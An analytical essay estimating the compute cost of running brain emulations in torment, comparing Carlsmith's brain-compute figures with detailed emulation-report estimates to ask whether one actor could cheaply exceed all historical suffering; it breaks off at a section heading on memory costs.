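# The Compute Cost of Digital Suffering: Could One Actor Cheaply Exceed the Suffering of All History?

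## The argument and the calculation it depends on

Proponents of the cheap-suffering argument hold that falling compute prices will let one actor with modest resources create more suffering than all of history has contained. The suffering would occur in digital minds, which are computer systems that have experiences of their own. In most versions, the victim is a whole brain emulation ("emulation" for short), which is software that reproduces the working of a particular brain closely enough to behave as that brain would. Nobody has built an emulation of a human brain, and the technology may be decades away.

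Its premises are few.

1. A computer can run a human brain as software.
2. Software of that kind can suffer.
3. Anyone who holds the software can copy it.
4. Computing power gets cheaper over time.
5. Therefore one actor could, at some point, afford to create more suffering than history has contained.

The four premises alone do not establish the conclusion, because computing could get cheaper for decades while a simulated life remained too expensive for anyone but a large state. Reaching the conclusion also requires the cost of a simulated year of suffering and an estimate of how many such years would match the historical total. The conclusion is about whether an actor could afford to cause that much suffering, not whether anyone would want to.

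### Who makes the argument

Saad and Bradley (2022), in *Digital Suffering*, argue that digital suffering could "quickly come to swamp" all the suffering of living things in the history of the planet. They define suffering as experience that is unpleasant for whoever has it and that is, other things being equal, bad to cause. Pain alone does not qualify, since people who seek out very spicy food feel some pain without suffering. They describe two ways this could happen. In the first, digital minds become cheap to produce and greatly outnumber biological ones, so the total suffering would be enormous even if each mind suffered no more than a person does. In the second, the minds are few but fast. Computers can process signals far more quickly than brains, so a digital mind might have more experiences in less time than any animal, and a small population might endure more suffering than all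 the biological creatures before it.

Saad and Bradley also suggest that some digital minds could undergo kinds of suffering worse than any in the biological world. Their extreme case is a short-lived "disutility monster" whose agony matters more than all other suffering put together. This possibility doesn't depend on running many minds or running them fast. It affects how much a simulated year counts, but not how much compute the year takes to simulate.

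Saad and Bradley compare digital suffering with all biological suffering on the planet, both human and animal. That makes the claim harder to test, because nobody knows which animals can suffer. Nearly all animals are invertebrates, and Saad and Bradley say it is unclear whether any or most of these suffer. They do not assume that the stakes of digital suffering exceed those of animal suffering. Total human suffering is easier to estimate, but an actor who could just exceed it might still fall far short of the total for the planet.

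Saad and Bradley leave open who would pay for the computers, but other writing considers a lone actor. In *Digital People Would Be An Even Bigger Deal*, an essay on how software copies of people would change the world, Karnofsky imagines a rule that lets server owners run anything on their servers, including a digital copy of any person. People might then force copies to work, experiment on them, or publish them so that every server owner could make and abuse more. He gives this as a reason to enforce basic rights for digital people, though he thinks a world with them could also turn out very well.

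The post *digital minds must be protected from torture*, on the Effective Altruism Forum, a discussion site for people trying to do good as effectively as possible, is mainly concerned with private computer owners. It expects AI to bring explosive economic growth and much more hardware. It also expects that private citizens will own some of that hardware and choose freely what to run on it, and that some will choose cruelty. The post addresses the objection that a sadist can already torture animals in secret by arguing that a designer could make digital minds capable of far more intense suffering than any organism, and could probably control its duration more easily. The first item in its closing list of neglected topics is a quantitative model of how much hardware there will be, how much of it consumers will own, and how many digital minds it could run.

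### Support for the premises

The premise that software can suffer is the hardest to establish. *Are You Living In a Computer Simulation?*, a paper on the chance that our own world is a simulation, assumes that silicon processors could support consciousness, as biological neurons do, if they implement the right computational structures and processes. The paper assumes only that a computer running a suitable program would in fact be conscious, not that this is necessarily true, and it acknowledges that the thesis is somewhat controversial.

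Saad and Bradley support something close to this assumption with an argument from the philosopher David Chalmers. Suppose scientists replace the neurons of a person looking at a red apple, one at a time, with chips that do the same job, until the whole brain is silicon. Suppose also that the experience at the end is very different, say green instead of red. Then the colour must have flipped somewhere along the way, and the scientists could switch the brain back and forth across that point, changing no more than a tenth of it each time. The person's experience would alternate between red and green, but because every part still does the same job, the person would notice nothing and keep reporting a red apple. Saad and Bradley find it implausible that a rational subject could miss such a change. They conclude that the silicon brain has experiences like the original's, so if the original could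 suffer, the replacement could too.

Saad and Bradley acknowledge that this argument is not neutral between theories of consciousness. For example, it counts against integrated information theory, which holds that consciousness depends on how tightly a system's physical parts interact as a whole. Someone with strong independent reasons to believe that theory could reject the argument. The argument also covers only systems that could be reached from a normal human being through a series of small changes, each preserving how the parts function. Saad and Bradley think that emulations would fit this condition especially well, so an emulation is the safest example to use when arguing that vast suffering could take little compute.

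The thought experiment requires each chip to do "the same job" as the neuron it replaces, but that phrase does not settle how finely the job must be described. For Saad and Bradley, the relevant level is whichever one suffices to determine how the person can behave, and they allow that it may be higher or lower than the level of neurons. The choice of level affects the fidelity the emulation needs, meaning how much biological detail it computes, from simple neurons down to single molecules. Greater fidelity takes more computing per simulated second.

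Copying is much less controversial. Shulman and Bostrom (2020), in *Sharing the World with Digital Minds*, observe that computers can copy software quickly and exactly wherever there is hardware to run the copies. The number of digital minds could therefore grow as much in a fraction of a human lifetime as a human population does in several centuries. They add in a footnote that an exact copy of a mind may be a new person or another instance of the same person, which matters to anyone who adds up suffering person by person.

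Shulman and Bostrom note that the cost of a given level of computing performance has fallen enormously, and they expect a year of life for a humanlike digital mind to become far cheaper than a year of life for a biological human. Their paper is mostly about how much good such minds could derive from few resources, but much of the reasoning also applies to misery. They suggest that evolution may have made the worst pains more intense than the best pleasures, because a few moments in a fire can prevent an animal from ever reproducing again, while no single meal affects its reproduction as much. More speculatively, they suggest that engineered minds might feel bliss or misery outside the human range.

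An earlier blog post, *Are pain and pleasure equally energy-efficient?* (2012), approaches the question in terms of energy. It starts from the premise that living things generate pain and pleasure at a very low density compared with what technology could eventually reach, since the Sun puts out vastly more energy than life on Earth takes in. This comparison concerns how much more suffering is physically possible, and doesn't establish what the computing power to produce it would cost.

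### From a brain to a bill

Estimating the cost of a simulated year starts with working out how much arithmetic it takes to emulate a brain. Engineers measure computing work in FLOPs, where one FLOP is a single arithmetic operation on decimal numbers, such as a multiplication. FLOP/s is the number of these operations a machine does per second. An emulation advances in small steps of simulated time, and at each step the computer calculates the next state of every simulated part from the current states of that part and the parts connected to it. The FLOP/s needed to keep pace with a living brain is the number of parts, times the operations per part per step, times the steps per second. A more detailed emulation needs more FLOP/s because it has more parts, more operations per part, and usually shorter steps.

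The machines best suited to this kind of work are graphics processing units (GPUs), chips that do many simple operations at once. GPU models differ in computing power, so analysts often convert them into H100-equivalents, where one unit is the computing power of one Nvidia H100, a data-center chip. Cloud companies rent out GPUs by the GPU-hour, which is one GPU for one hour. Price-performance is the computing speed that a dollar buys, adjusted for inflation, so the premise that computing gets cheaper means that price-performance rises.

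Besides doing the arithmetic, the chips must hold the brain's current state in memory, including the strength of every connection between neurons. The emulation needs enough chips to meet the larger of these two requirements. If the state fills forty chips and the arithmetic would occupy only ten, the emulation needs forty, and engineers call it memory-bound.

A subjective year is a year as the emulated person lives it, however long it takes on the clock outside. Speedup is subjective time divided by clock time, so a speedup of 5 gives five subjective years per calendar year. Roache, drawing on Bostrom, gives an example in *Enhanced punishment*, a blog post about prison sentences. At a speedup of one million, an uploaded convict could serve a thousand-year sentence in eight and a half hours (more exactly, about eight and three-quarters). Roache says she does not advocate such punishments,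 but remarks that this would be much cheaper for the taxpayer than keeping a prisoner alive for a thousand calendar years. She may well be right, but her comparison leaves out the cost of the computer. Running a mind a million times faster means doing a million times as much arithmetic each second, so Shulman and Bostrom say that speedup requires paying for more hardware.

With these terms the cost of one subjective year is

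cost per subjective year = chips needed × 8,760 hours × hourly price ÷ speedup

A year has 8,760 hours. "Chips needed" means the number of chips that run the emulation at the chosen speedup, which may be far more than the number that run it in real time. The hourly price is what one chip costs per hour, including electricity. A renter can find it on the bill. An owner divides the purchase price by the chip's lifetime in hours and adds the hourly cost of electricity. For example, a chip that costs $17,520 and lasts two years comes to $1 an hour before electricity.

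The other half of the calculation concerns history. Its unit is the person-year, one person living for one year, so that a hundred people who each live fifty years make up 5,000 person-years. An average year of a past life was presumably not a year of continuous torment, and a simulated year could be. The intensity ratio is the number of average historical person-years that one simulated year of torment counts for. Dividing by it gives the historical threshold, the number of simulated years of torment that would equal the suffering of all past lives:

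simulated years needed = person-years in history ÷ intensity ratio

total cost = cost per subjective year × simulated years needed

An example with invented numbers shows how the formulas behave. Suppose an emulation needs 10 chips to run in real time, at $1 per chip per hour. One subjective year then costs 10 × 8,760 × $1 ÷ 1, or $87,600. If history contains one billion person-years, and one simulated year of torment counts for 100 of them, the actor needs ten million simulated years. These cost $876 billion, which almost nobody could pay. If the price of computing falls by a factor of a thousand, the total drops to $876 million, which a billionaire could pay. If a year of torment also counts for 10,000 historical years instead of 100, the total falls to $8.76 million, solely because of a different judgement about how bad the torment is.

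Running the toy emulation 5 times faster doesn't lower its cost per emulated year if it then needs 50 chips, because 50 × 8,760 × $1 ÷ 5 is still $87,600. A speedup saves money only when the number of chips grows by a smaller factor than the speed. That can happen when an emulation is memory-bound and part of the chips' arithmetic capacity sits idle.

Since the formulas only multiply and divide, an error in any one input throws the total off by the same factor. If three of the inputs could each be wrong by a factor of 100 in either direction, the total could be wrong by a factor of a million. Estimates of this kind are therefore useful mainly for their order of magnitude.

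The formulas also leave out the cost of scanning a brain and writing the software, though an actor who steals or downloads a finished emulation avoids that expense. They omit the computing power needed to simulate a body and surroundings for the emulated person. And a total in dollars does not show how much hardware must run at the same time. To get through ten million subjective years in ten calendar years without any speedup, the toy actor would have to run a million emulations at once on ten million chips, whatever the price of each chip.

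Writers on digital minds disagree about what belongs in these formulas and whether the result would mean much. Some expect simulated torment to be cheap, because a brain needs only a moderate amount of computing and the price of computing will keep falling. Others expect faithful emulation to stay expensive, because the biological detail that matters may require far more computing than simple estimates allow, and chips cannot improve forever. Still others argue that even an accurate dollar cost per simulated year would not measure suffering, because the amount of suffering in that year depends on questions about minds that cannot be settled by calculating costs.

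## The case that simulated torment will be cheap

People who expect simulated torment to be cheap rely mainly on an estimate of how much arithmetic a human-level mind requires. If it needs about 10^15 floating-point operations per second (FLOP/s), a single data-center chip can run it in real time, and a year of its experience costs less than most new cars. Joe Carlsmith, who trained in philosophy, makes the fullest argument for a figure of that size in a report for Open Philanthropy, a grant-maker now called Coefficient Giving.

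### Carlsmith's four methods

Carlsmith (2020), in *How Much Computational Power Does It Take to Match the Human Brain?*, tried to estimate how many FLOP/s would be enough to perform any cognitive task the human brain can. Open Philanthropy wanted the estimate for its forecasts of when advanced AI might arrive, and suffering was not part of the question. He consulted more than thirty experts and considered four methods.

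He compares the project to planning a bridge. A builder who knows of only one bridge can count its bricks and conclude that this many are enough, but a better design might need fewer. Similarly, we can use the brain to show that a certain FLOP/s budget would suffice, but not that it is the smallest possible one. This supports the case that simulating torment will take little compute, since better software might do the same work with less.

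The mechanistic method adds up the arithmetic needed to model the signals brain cells send one another. Each cell, or neuron, signals by firing brief electrical pulses called spikes, which affect other neurons at junctions called synapses. Carlsmith reasons that a process inside a cell matters to the brain's performance only if it changes the signals the cell sends. A model that gets the signals right can therefore leave out much of the cell's chemistry.

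Most estimates give the brain between 10^14 and 10^15 synapses. Carlsmith assumes that each one receives 0.1 to 1 spikes per second. Some earlier writers assumed about 100, but spikes cost energy. He cites a calculation by Lennie (2003) that an average of 1.8 spikes per second per neuron would use more energy than the whole brain normally consumes. In the simplest model, a spike adds a fixed amount, the strength of the synapse, to the voltage of the receiving neuron, which takes one addition, or one FLOP. To allow for complications, such as the way a spike's effect rises and fades over some milliseconds, Carlsmith's upper figure is 100 FLOPs per spike. Multiplying these together gives

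10^14 to 10^15 synapses × 0.1 to 1 spikes per second × 1 to 100 FLOPs per spike = 10^13 to 10^17 FLOP/s

The computer must also work out when each of the brain's roughly 10^11 neurons fires. A very simple rule like those common in artificial neural networks, applied every ten milliseconds, takes 10^13 FLOP/s for the whole brain. A model by Izhikevich that reproduces many firing patterns of real neurons takes about 10^15. The Hodgkin-Huxley model, a classic set of equations for the electrical currents through a neuron's membrane, takes about 10^17. Carlsmith thinks Hodgkin-Huxley has more detail than the brain's tasks require, so the top of his range is somewhat higher than he thinks necessary.

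Carlsmith allows up to another 100 FLOPs per spike for learning, which changes the strengths of synapses, and he calls this one of the largest uncertainties in the method. The brain also signals in other ways, including through chemicals that spread between cells and the activity of non-neuronal cells called glia. Most of these are slower, less precisely aimed or less common than spikes, and he doubts they would add much to the estimate.

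Carlsmith also gives reasons why 10^13 to 10^17 FLOP/s might be too high. One comes from applying his method to the V100, an Nvidia data-center chip with about 2 × 10^10 transistors that runs at about 10^9 clock ticks per second. Someone who didn't understand the chip might count one FLOP per transistor per tick and conclude that matching it takes 2 × 10^19 FLOP/s. The chip actually performs about 10^14, which is 200,000 times less. Counting synapses could overestimate the brain's compute in the same way. Single neurons are unreliable, so the brain may use large groups of them to represent one quantity, and he cites evidence that the activity of local networks of thousands of neurons varies along only about ten dimensions.

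The chip example does not prove that the brain estimate is too high. Carlsmith warns that a modeller who has not found a level of description that reproduces the brain's abilities could just as easily estimate too low. He lists several reasons the number could be higher, including complex computation in the branches of each neuron and a need to update every synapse each millisecond instead of only when a spike arrives. These updates would take at least 10^17 to 10^18 FLOP/s. He finds the reasons for lower numbers more convincing, but adds that it is generally easier to show that an amount of compute is enough than that it is necessary.

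The functional method takes a part of the brain whose job a computer can already do, then scales up the compute that job takes to the size of the whole brain. The usual example is the retina, the nerve tissue at the back of the eye. The roboticist Hans Moravec treated its job as detecting edges and motion. He multiplied a million output cells by 100 calculations per detection and ten detections per second, which gives 10^9 calculations per second. The brain is up to 100,000 times as large as the retina, so the whole brain would need up to 10^14. More recent neural networks that predict the spikes of retinal cells need far more, about 10^13 to 10^14 FLOP/s for the retina alone, and scaling up from those gives 10^16 to 10^20 for the whole brain. Carlsmith puts less weight on this method because the retina does a narrow job and differs in many ways from the rest of the brain. Estimates from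 the visual cortex, which processes sight, give him weak evidence that his mechanistic range isn't much too low.

The limit method uses physical limits to estimate an upper bound on the FLOP/s needed to match the brain. The Landauer limit is the least energy needed to erase one bit of information at a given temperature. Since the brain runs on about 20 watts, it cannot erase more than roughly 10^22 bits per second. Carlsmith thinks it unlikely that the required FLOP/s exceeds the bounds this method suggests, but he doesn't consider the method conclusive, because the brain may use biochemical interactions that take very little energy but would require a great deal of computation to simulate on a digital computer.

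The communication method estimates the brain's computing power from how fast it moves information around. Carlsmith relies on *Brain performance in FLOPS*, a web page from AI Impacts, a project that researches the future of AI. AI Impacts put the brain at 0.18 to 6.4 × 10^14 traversed edges per second (TEPS), a measure of how fast a computer can follow connections through a network. It also found that a handful of supercomputers had roughly the same ratio of TEPS to FLOP/s. If the brain had that ratio too, it would perform about 10^16 to 3 × 10^17 FLOP/s. AI Impacts had not investigated whether the brain's ratio should be similar, and Carlsmith had not vetted the estimate.

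He concludes that 10^15 FLOP/s is more likely than not enough to perform tasks as well as the human brain, given the right software, and puts the chance that more than 10^21 is required at under 10%. He cautions readers not to put much weight on these subjective estimates. He also suspects that the experts he interviewed favored low figures more than a representative sample would have. "More likely than not" allows for nearly even odds that 10^15 is too little, and the two thresholds differ by a factor of a million.

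Carlsmith's figure of 10^15 FLOP/s for the human brain is still the usual starting point, and Shiller (2026) uses it as a benchmark in *Estimating the Scale of Digital Minds*. The projections Shiller puts first, however, use a much smaller benchmark, the language model Llama-2 7B, which has seven billion parameters, while the brain has 10^14 or more synapses. On that benchmark, a moderate growth scenario gives about half a billion digital minds in 2035 from 0.01% of the world's AI computing power. Shiller counts systems as digital minds by observable traits such as stable goals and personality, and leaves open whether they feel anything. *The Cognitive Kardashev Scale* (2026), a paper on the physical limits of a civilisation's computing, uses a central value of 10^16 FLOP/s for the brain, within a range of 10^15 to 10^17. It treats this value as a rough yardstick and does not claim that this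 much computing would reproduce a mind.

### What a year would cost

An H100 performs about 10^15 FLOP/s on low-precision numbers, which are numbers stored in few bits. Low precision seems appropriate here, because studies suggest that a synapse has only a limited number of distinguishable strengths, and Carlsmith guesses that 8 bits per number would be adequate. Suppose that renting an H100 costs $2 an hour, a round figure, since actual prices vary between providers and contracts. One chip then runs one mind in real time, and

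cost per subjective year = 1 chip × 8,760 hours × $2 ÷ 1 = $17,520

or about $17,500. That is $48 a day. When Carlsmith wrote his report, the same arithmetic would have taken ten V100s at roughly $10,000 each, and proponents expect prices to keep falling.

The cost of a subjective year is proportional to the FLOP/s figure. At 10^13, the bottom of Carlsmith's mechanistic range, a hundred minds could share one chip and a subjective year would cost $175. At 10^17, the top of the range, each mind would need a hundred chips and a year would cost $1.75 million. At 10^21, which he thinks is unlikely to be necessary, a year would cost $17.5 billion, and only a large state or one of the biggest companies could pay for even one victim.

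At the central estimate of $17,500 per subjective year, many people in rich countries could afford to keep one mind in torment for a year. A million dollars would buy about 57 subjective years, and a billion dollars about 57,000. These totals are appalling, but they are small next to the more than eight billion person-years that people live every calendar year. Exceeding the suffering of all history would therefore also require much cheaper computing, or a year of torment that counts as much as a great many ordinary years.

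### Earlier estimates

Several writers besides Moravec estimated the brain's computing power before Carlsmith did, including the philosopher Nick Bostrom, the inventor and futurist Ray Kurzweil, and the engineer Eric Drexler. The table gives their figures as Carlsmith reports them and what each one counted. The last column uses the $2 price of an H100-hour and treats each "calculation" or "operation" as one FLOP, which is only roughly accurate.

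| Estimate | Operations per second | What it counted | Cost per subjective year |
|---|---|---|---|
| Moravec (1988) | 10^14 | Edge and motion detection in the retina, scaled up by size | $1,750 |
| Bostrom (1998) | 10^17 | Signals at synapses, 100 per second, 5 bits each | $1.75 million |
| Kurzweil (1999) | 2 × 10^16 | 10^14 connections, 200 calculations per second each | $350,000 |
| Kurzweil (2005), from brain regions | 10^14 to 10^15 | Simulations of sound localisation and of part of the cerebellum, scaled up | $1,750 to $17,500 |
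| Kurzweil (2005), upper bound | 10^19 | 10^16 synaptic events per second, 1,000 calculations each, to capture a personality | $175 million |
| Drexler (2019) | Up to 10^15 | AI systems for images, speech and translation, compared with matching brain functions | Up to $17,500 |
| AI Impacts | 10^16 to 3 × 10^17 | Communication within the brain, converted to FLOP/s | $175,000 to $5.3 million |
| Carlsmith (2020) | 10^15 | Mainly spikes at synapses, 0.1 to 1 per second | $17,500 |

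The estimates differ partly because they assume different firing rates. If Bostrom had used one signal per second instead of 100, his estimate would have been about 10^15. The same rate would bring Kurzweil's 1999 figure down to 10^14. Anyone who accepts the energy argument for low firing rates has a reason to favour the lower estimates in the table.

Not all of the rows are independent, though, because Bostrom's estimate, Kurzweil's 1999 figure, his upper bound and Carlsmith's own figure all count signals at synapses and assign some arithmetic to each. Carlsmith calls this the most common approach and points out that if it is wrong, none of the estimates built on it is a good guide. Kurzweil's upper bound, which is 10,000 times Carlsmith's central figure, is especially relevant to torment because he meant it for a simulation that captures a personality. AI Impacts found estimates ranging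 from 10^12 to 10^28, but says it has not substantially reviewed the literature since 2015. The higher figures generally come from simulating the brain in finer biological detail.

### From cheap to uncontrolled

A low price alone would not enable private individuals to create simulated torment. Uranium ore is cheap too, but turning it into a weapon takes a large industrial plant. Proponents think digital minds are different because the hard part, scanning a brain and writing the software to run it, happens only once, after which the mind is a file that can be copied.

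Copying the file costs almost nothing compared with creating it. *The Cognitive Kardashev Scale* puts the brain's memory at about 10^15 bytes. That much data fits on 34 hard drives of 30 terabytes each, and sending it over a connection of ten gigabits per second takes a little over nine days. Stealing a copy would be inconvenient, but it would not require a laboratory, a brain scanner or any knowledge of neuroscience. A stolen copy is also much harder to recover than a stolen object, because the thief may have made more copies.

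One short story published online imagines such a theft. A company secretly uploads the brain of a billionaire's son. In 2029 intruders exploit a flaw in common server software and post the emulation, along with the code that runs it, on a public website. The site's operators remove it quickly, but someone has already sold a copy to a foreign government. Its officials run the son in a simulated hell and show him to his father on a video call to force the father to hand over a secret key. The company had built a failsafe that wipes every copy it can reach over a network, but one copy survives. The author closes by asking what we should do in a future where "unimaginable torture is free".

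In the story, one consumer graphics card can run a person, and the arithmetic makes this more plausible than it sounds. The emulation has 90 trillion synapses. At 0.1 to 1 spikes per second and one FLOP per spike, it needs roughly 10^13 to 10^14 FLOP/s, which is the bottom of Carlsmith's mechanistic range. A high-end gaming card can perform about 5 × 10^13 FLOP/s. The estimate is this low because it assumes the simplest possible synapse. The story also gives each person a few terabytes of memory, far more than any such card holds, and assumes that the price of memory has collapsed.

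The scale of the threat is harder to believe than the story's use of a graphics card. The officials threaten trillions of hours of torture. At $2 per simulated hour, one trillion hours would cost $2 trillion. The story's best machines are supercomputers that run a thousand people each, and even a million of them would need about six weeks to simulate a trillion hours. A government might conceivably do that, but someone with a stolen file and a gaming card could not.

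Torturing an emulation would also be easier to hide than torturing a prisoner. A prisoner needs a building and food, and neighbours may hear screams, while an emulation needs a computer that looks like any other. If the emulation runs on rented chips, the cloud company may see only a paying customer who keeps the chips busy. The Effective Altruism Forum post on private computer owners raises this as an open problem. Its author suspects that preventing abuse completely would require intensive monitoring of what people run, which would threaten privacy and concentrate power in whoever does the monitoring. The author suggests that defences against engineered diseases may eventually require similar monitoring, so advocates of the two causes could become political allies. The author also warns that society could settle into arrangements that make good protections impossible to introduce later,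 which is a reason not to leave the problem to smarter minds in the future.

Secrecy gets harder as the scale increases. Someone who rents one H100 is one customer among many, while someone who rents a million at $2 an hour each spends $17.5 billion a year, and cloud companies know customers of that size very well. Copying, theft and concealment are therefore strong reasons to think that many people could each torment a few minds unnoticed, but weaker reasons to think that one actor could quietly exceed the suffering of all history, unless computing becomes so cheap that a vast number of simulated years could run on an unremarkable amount of hardware.

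Shiller expects the number of digital minds to depend more on what people want than on how much computing power exists, since people can use only so many assistants, tutors and virtual friends. But someone who wants to cause as much suffering as possible would never have enough victims. Only money and hardware would limit this actor, so the cost per subjective year matters more to them than to anyone else.

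### What the estimate leaves out

Proponents have to concede that the $17,500 is the price of matching what a brain can do. Carlsmith defines a task only by its inputs and outputs, such as reading the description of a software problem and producing code that solves it. He explicitly leaves out consciousness, moral status and continuity with a particular person's identity, so a system that meets his standard may or may not have them. It need not be an emulation of anyone, and its ability to do a person's work doesn't establish that it can suffer.

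A defender of the view that simulated torment will be cheap can narrow this gap by relying only on the mechanistic method, which models individual neurons and synapses. Two people's brains differ in how their neurons connect and how strongly, but they have roughly similar numbers of synapses. If simulating a generic brain at that level of detail takes 10^15 FLOP/s, simulating a particular person's brain may take about as much. Saad and Bradley's thought experiment, in which chips replace neurons one at a time, would then give some reason to think that the simulation has experiences like the person's, as long as the simulated neurons do the same job as the real ones.

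This defence means giving up the functional method, because an artificial system that does the retina's job may work nothing like a retina. It also undermines much of the case for figures far below 10^15, because treating a group of thousands of neurons as a few variables discards the individual neurons that the replacement argument relies on. The methods that match the brain's abilities with the least compute therefore have the weakest case for reproducing its suffering. Someone whose theory of consciousness allows very unbrainlike software to suffer could accept the lower figures, but would need a separate argument for that theory.

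Proponents also concede that nobody has the software. The roundworm *C. elegans* has only 302 neurons, and scientists have had a map of their connections since 1986. Carlsmith reports that, as of 2020, no simulation of the worm behaved like the real animal across a wide range of conditions. He says creating software to match the human brain may be very hard, but he doesn't estimate how hard.

Finally, Carlsmith counts only arithmetic, assuming that the computer has enough memory and moves data quickly enough to keep its arithmetic units fully busy. He notes that FLOP/s are often not the bottleneck in brain modelling. A memory-bound emulation would need more than one H100, so a subjective year would cost more than $17,500.

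## The case that a faithful emulation stays expensive

Memory alone could raise the cost of a subjective year from $17,500 to tens of millions of dollars. A brain with 170 trillion synapses, a number within the range Carlsmith uses, would need 170 terabytes (170 trillion bytes) to store the strength of each synapse in one byte, or 8 bits, which he thought adequate. An H100 has 80 gigabytes of fast memory, so the strengths would fill 2,125 chips even if one chip could do all the arithmetic. At $2 an hour each, those chips would cost about $37 million a year.

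This calculation uses the simplest possible synapse. People who expect faithful emulation to stay expensive think it needs more elaborate neurons and synapses, which take more arithmetic and memory.

### Two scenarios for a human brain

*State of Brain Emulation Report 2025* (Zanichelli, Schons et al., 2025) surveys work since 2008 on recording, mapping and simulating brains, and estimates the hardware an emulation would need. It leaves out consciousness, so its estimates are for reproducing a brain's electrical activity.

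They distinguish a simulation, which only has to match a system's outputs, from an emulation, which has to produce those outputs through the same internal causes as the original, at some chosen level of detail. Their example of a simulation is a language model trained on someone's diary. It might write like the diarist, but if asked about a childhood memory missing from the diary, it would most likely invent one.

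Zanichelli and colleagues call the hardware requirements "radically uncertain" because nobody knows how much biological detail a faithful emulation needs. They work through two scenarios as reference points.

The simple scenario uses leaky integrate-and-fire neurons. Each has one changing quantity, its voltage, which rises with incoming signals and leaks back toward a resting level. When the voltage crosses a threshold, the neuron fires and resets. Each synapse responds to a spike with a current that rises and fades along a fixed curve.

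The detailed scenario models neurons with the Hodgkin-Huxley equations and divides each one into five compartments. Each compartment has its own voltage and currents and influences its neighbours, so the model can capture some of the computation in a neuron's branches. The synapses follow the Tsodyks-Markram model, which gives each synapse a pool of resources, roughly its supply of chemical messenger. The pool runs down when the sending neuron fires repeatedly, then recovers.

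To count operations, Zanichelli and colleagues follow a method from Skocik and Long (2014), with separate totals for neurons and synapses. A typical step of simulated time is a tenth of a millisecond, which makes 10,000 steps a second. Their published data for the detailed scenario work out to 345 FLOPs per neuron per step and 8 per synapse per step. With 86 billion neurons and 170 trillion synapses, that gives

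neurons: 8.6 × 10^10 × 345 × 10,000 = 3.0 × 10^17 FLOP/s

synapses: 1.7 × 10^14 × 8 × 10,000 = 1.4 × 10^19 FLOP/s

The total is about 1.4 × 10^19 FLOP/s, and 98% of it is for simulating synapses. This total is 14,000 times Carlsmith's central figure, mostly because Carlsmith counts a synapse's arithmetic only when a spike arrives, while this method counts it 10,000 times a second.

Even the simple scenario takes a lot of compute when counted this way. A leaky integrate-and-fire neuron takes 4 to 40 FLOPs per simulated millisecond, so all 86 billion neurons need 3 × 10^14 to 3 × 10^15 FLOP/s. But if each synapse takes one operation per step, the synapses add 1.7 × 10^18 FLOP/s.

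The detailed scenario needs about 16 bytes of memory per synapse: four for the address of the receiving neuron and four for each of three changing quantities. For 170 trillion synapses, that comes to 2.7 petabytes (2,700 terabytes). The web summary in *State of Brain Emulation 2025* (Zanichelli, Schons and colleagues, 2025) gives similar figures for a human-scale emulation, about 10^19 FLOP/s and 1 to 3 petabytes. It lists memory capacity and the connections between chips as the main bottlenecks.

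A faithful emulation could need more compute than either scenario estimates. Both leave out glial cells, the slow chemical signals that adjust whole brain regions, and long-term plasticity, the lasting changes in synapses that underlie learning. Without long-term plasticity, the emulated person could not form new memories. A more realistic neuron model might also need hundreds of compartments instead of five.

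Zanichelli and colleagues nevertheless conclude that emulating a human brain is within reach of the largest computing clusters. They compare the compute required with that of Colossus, xAI's cluster of 100,000 H100s, which can in theory perform more than 10^20 FLOP/s.

### Why an H100 does less than its rating

In 2026 an analyst posted a longer calculation online that starts from the detailed scenario and ends with a number of chips and a price. The analyst was asking whether emulations could make the arrival of advanced AI safer, and set aside whether emulations would have moral status. The analyst wrote the main text, but the chip counts come from an appendix that Anthropic's AI system Claude mostly wrote. The analyst describes the appendices as rough estimates, so each step of the arithmetic needs checking.

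An H100 reaches 10^15 FLOP/s only on its tensor cores, circuits that multiply large, full grids of numbers. A brain simulation doesn't have that structure. Each neuron connects to a few thousand others among billions, so the numbers the chip needs lie scattered through its memory and most of the grid would be zeros. The simulation has to use the chip's general-purpose cores, which perform 67 trillion FLOP/s on 32-bit numbers, or about 130 trillion on 16-bit numbers. At 67 trillion, the detailed scenario needs

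1.4 × 10^19 ÷ 6.7 × 10^13 ≈ 209,000 chips

At $2 an hour each, the GPUs would cost $3.7 billion per subjective year. Colossus would also lose its apparent margin, because its 100,000 H100s would reach 1.3 × 10^19 FLOP/s on their general-purpose cores with 16-bit numbers, slightly too little to emulate one person in real time.

The same correction applies to lower estimates. If software that needs 10^15 FLOP/s has the irregular structure of a brain, it takes about eight H100s instead of one, and the cost of running it for a year rises from $17,500 to $140,000, not counting memory.

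A simulation that updates everything at every step also has to move a great deal of data. Reading 16 bytes for each of 170 trillion synapses 10,000 times a second means reading 2.7 × 10^19 bytes per second. One H100 can read about 3 trillion bytes per second, so the emulation would need about nine million chips just to fetch its data. The analyst assumes that arranging the data well could cut this by a factor of ten or more, and estimates 400,000 to 1,000,000 chips. One emulated person would then cost $7 billion to $17.5 billion a year.

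### Updating a synapse only when a spike arrives

Most of that work is unnecessary. Neurons in the cortex fire about one to five times a second on average, so no spike has arrived in more than 99.9% of the synapse updates. Between spikes, the three quantities in a Tsodyks-Markram synapse decay exponentially. A program can therefore skip updating the synapse until the next spike, then calculate each quantity's decay in one step and add the spike's effect. This approach is called event-driven simulation.

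By the appendix's count, one such update takes about 100 FLOPs. At one spike per second, a synapse then needs 100 FLOP/s instead of 80,000, an 800-fold reduction. The reduction for the whole emulation is much smaller, because Hodgkin-Huxley neurons change continuously and still need an update at every step, which takes 3.0 × 10^17 FLOP/s however the synapses are handled. GPUs are also inefficient at handling scattered events, and spikes must travel between chips. The analyst allows for an overall reduction of 10 to 50 times, with 25 as the central value.

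Zanichelli and colleagues also expect event-driven simulation to greatly reduce the arithmetic, but warn that the gains shrink in large, densely connected networks with many spikes. Most current simulation software lacks the tools for event-driven simulation. The published speed tests behind the analyst's estimate cover networks on a single GPU, so they don't show how much passing spikes among 20,000 GPUs would slow the simulation.

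The analyst first adds long-term plasticity, since an emulation without it would behave plausibly for only seconds or minutes. This roughly doubles the compute required, to 3 × 10^19 FLOP/s. The 25-fold saving then reduces it to 1.2 × 10^18 FLOP/s.

The appendix counts the saving from 16-bit numbers twice. These numbers let a chip do about twice as many operations per second, so the appendix halves the arithmetic, but it then also divides by the doubled speed and arrives at about 5,000 chips. Counting the saving once gives about 9,000. The mistake doesn't affect the analyst's final price, because memory requires more chips than either figure.

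The appendix also claims too confidently that moving data is no longer a problem. It assumes that at one spike per second, the chips read and rewrite 64 bytes per synapse, or 1.1 × 10^16 bytes per second in total, and that scattered access reaches only 10% to 30% of a chip's peak rate. Those assumptions require 12,000 to 36,000 H100s. Storing the same synapses takes about 40,000, so the margin may be small. If neurons averaged three spikes a second, the traffic would triple, and data movement could again determine the number of chips.

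### Paying for memory

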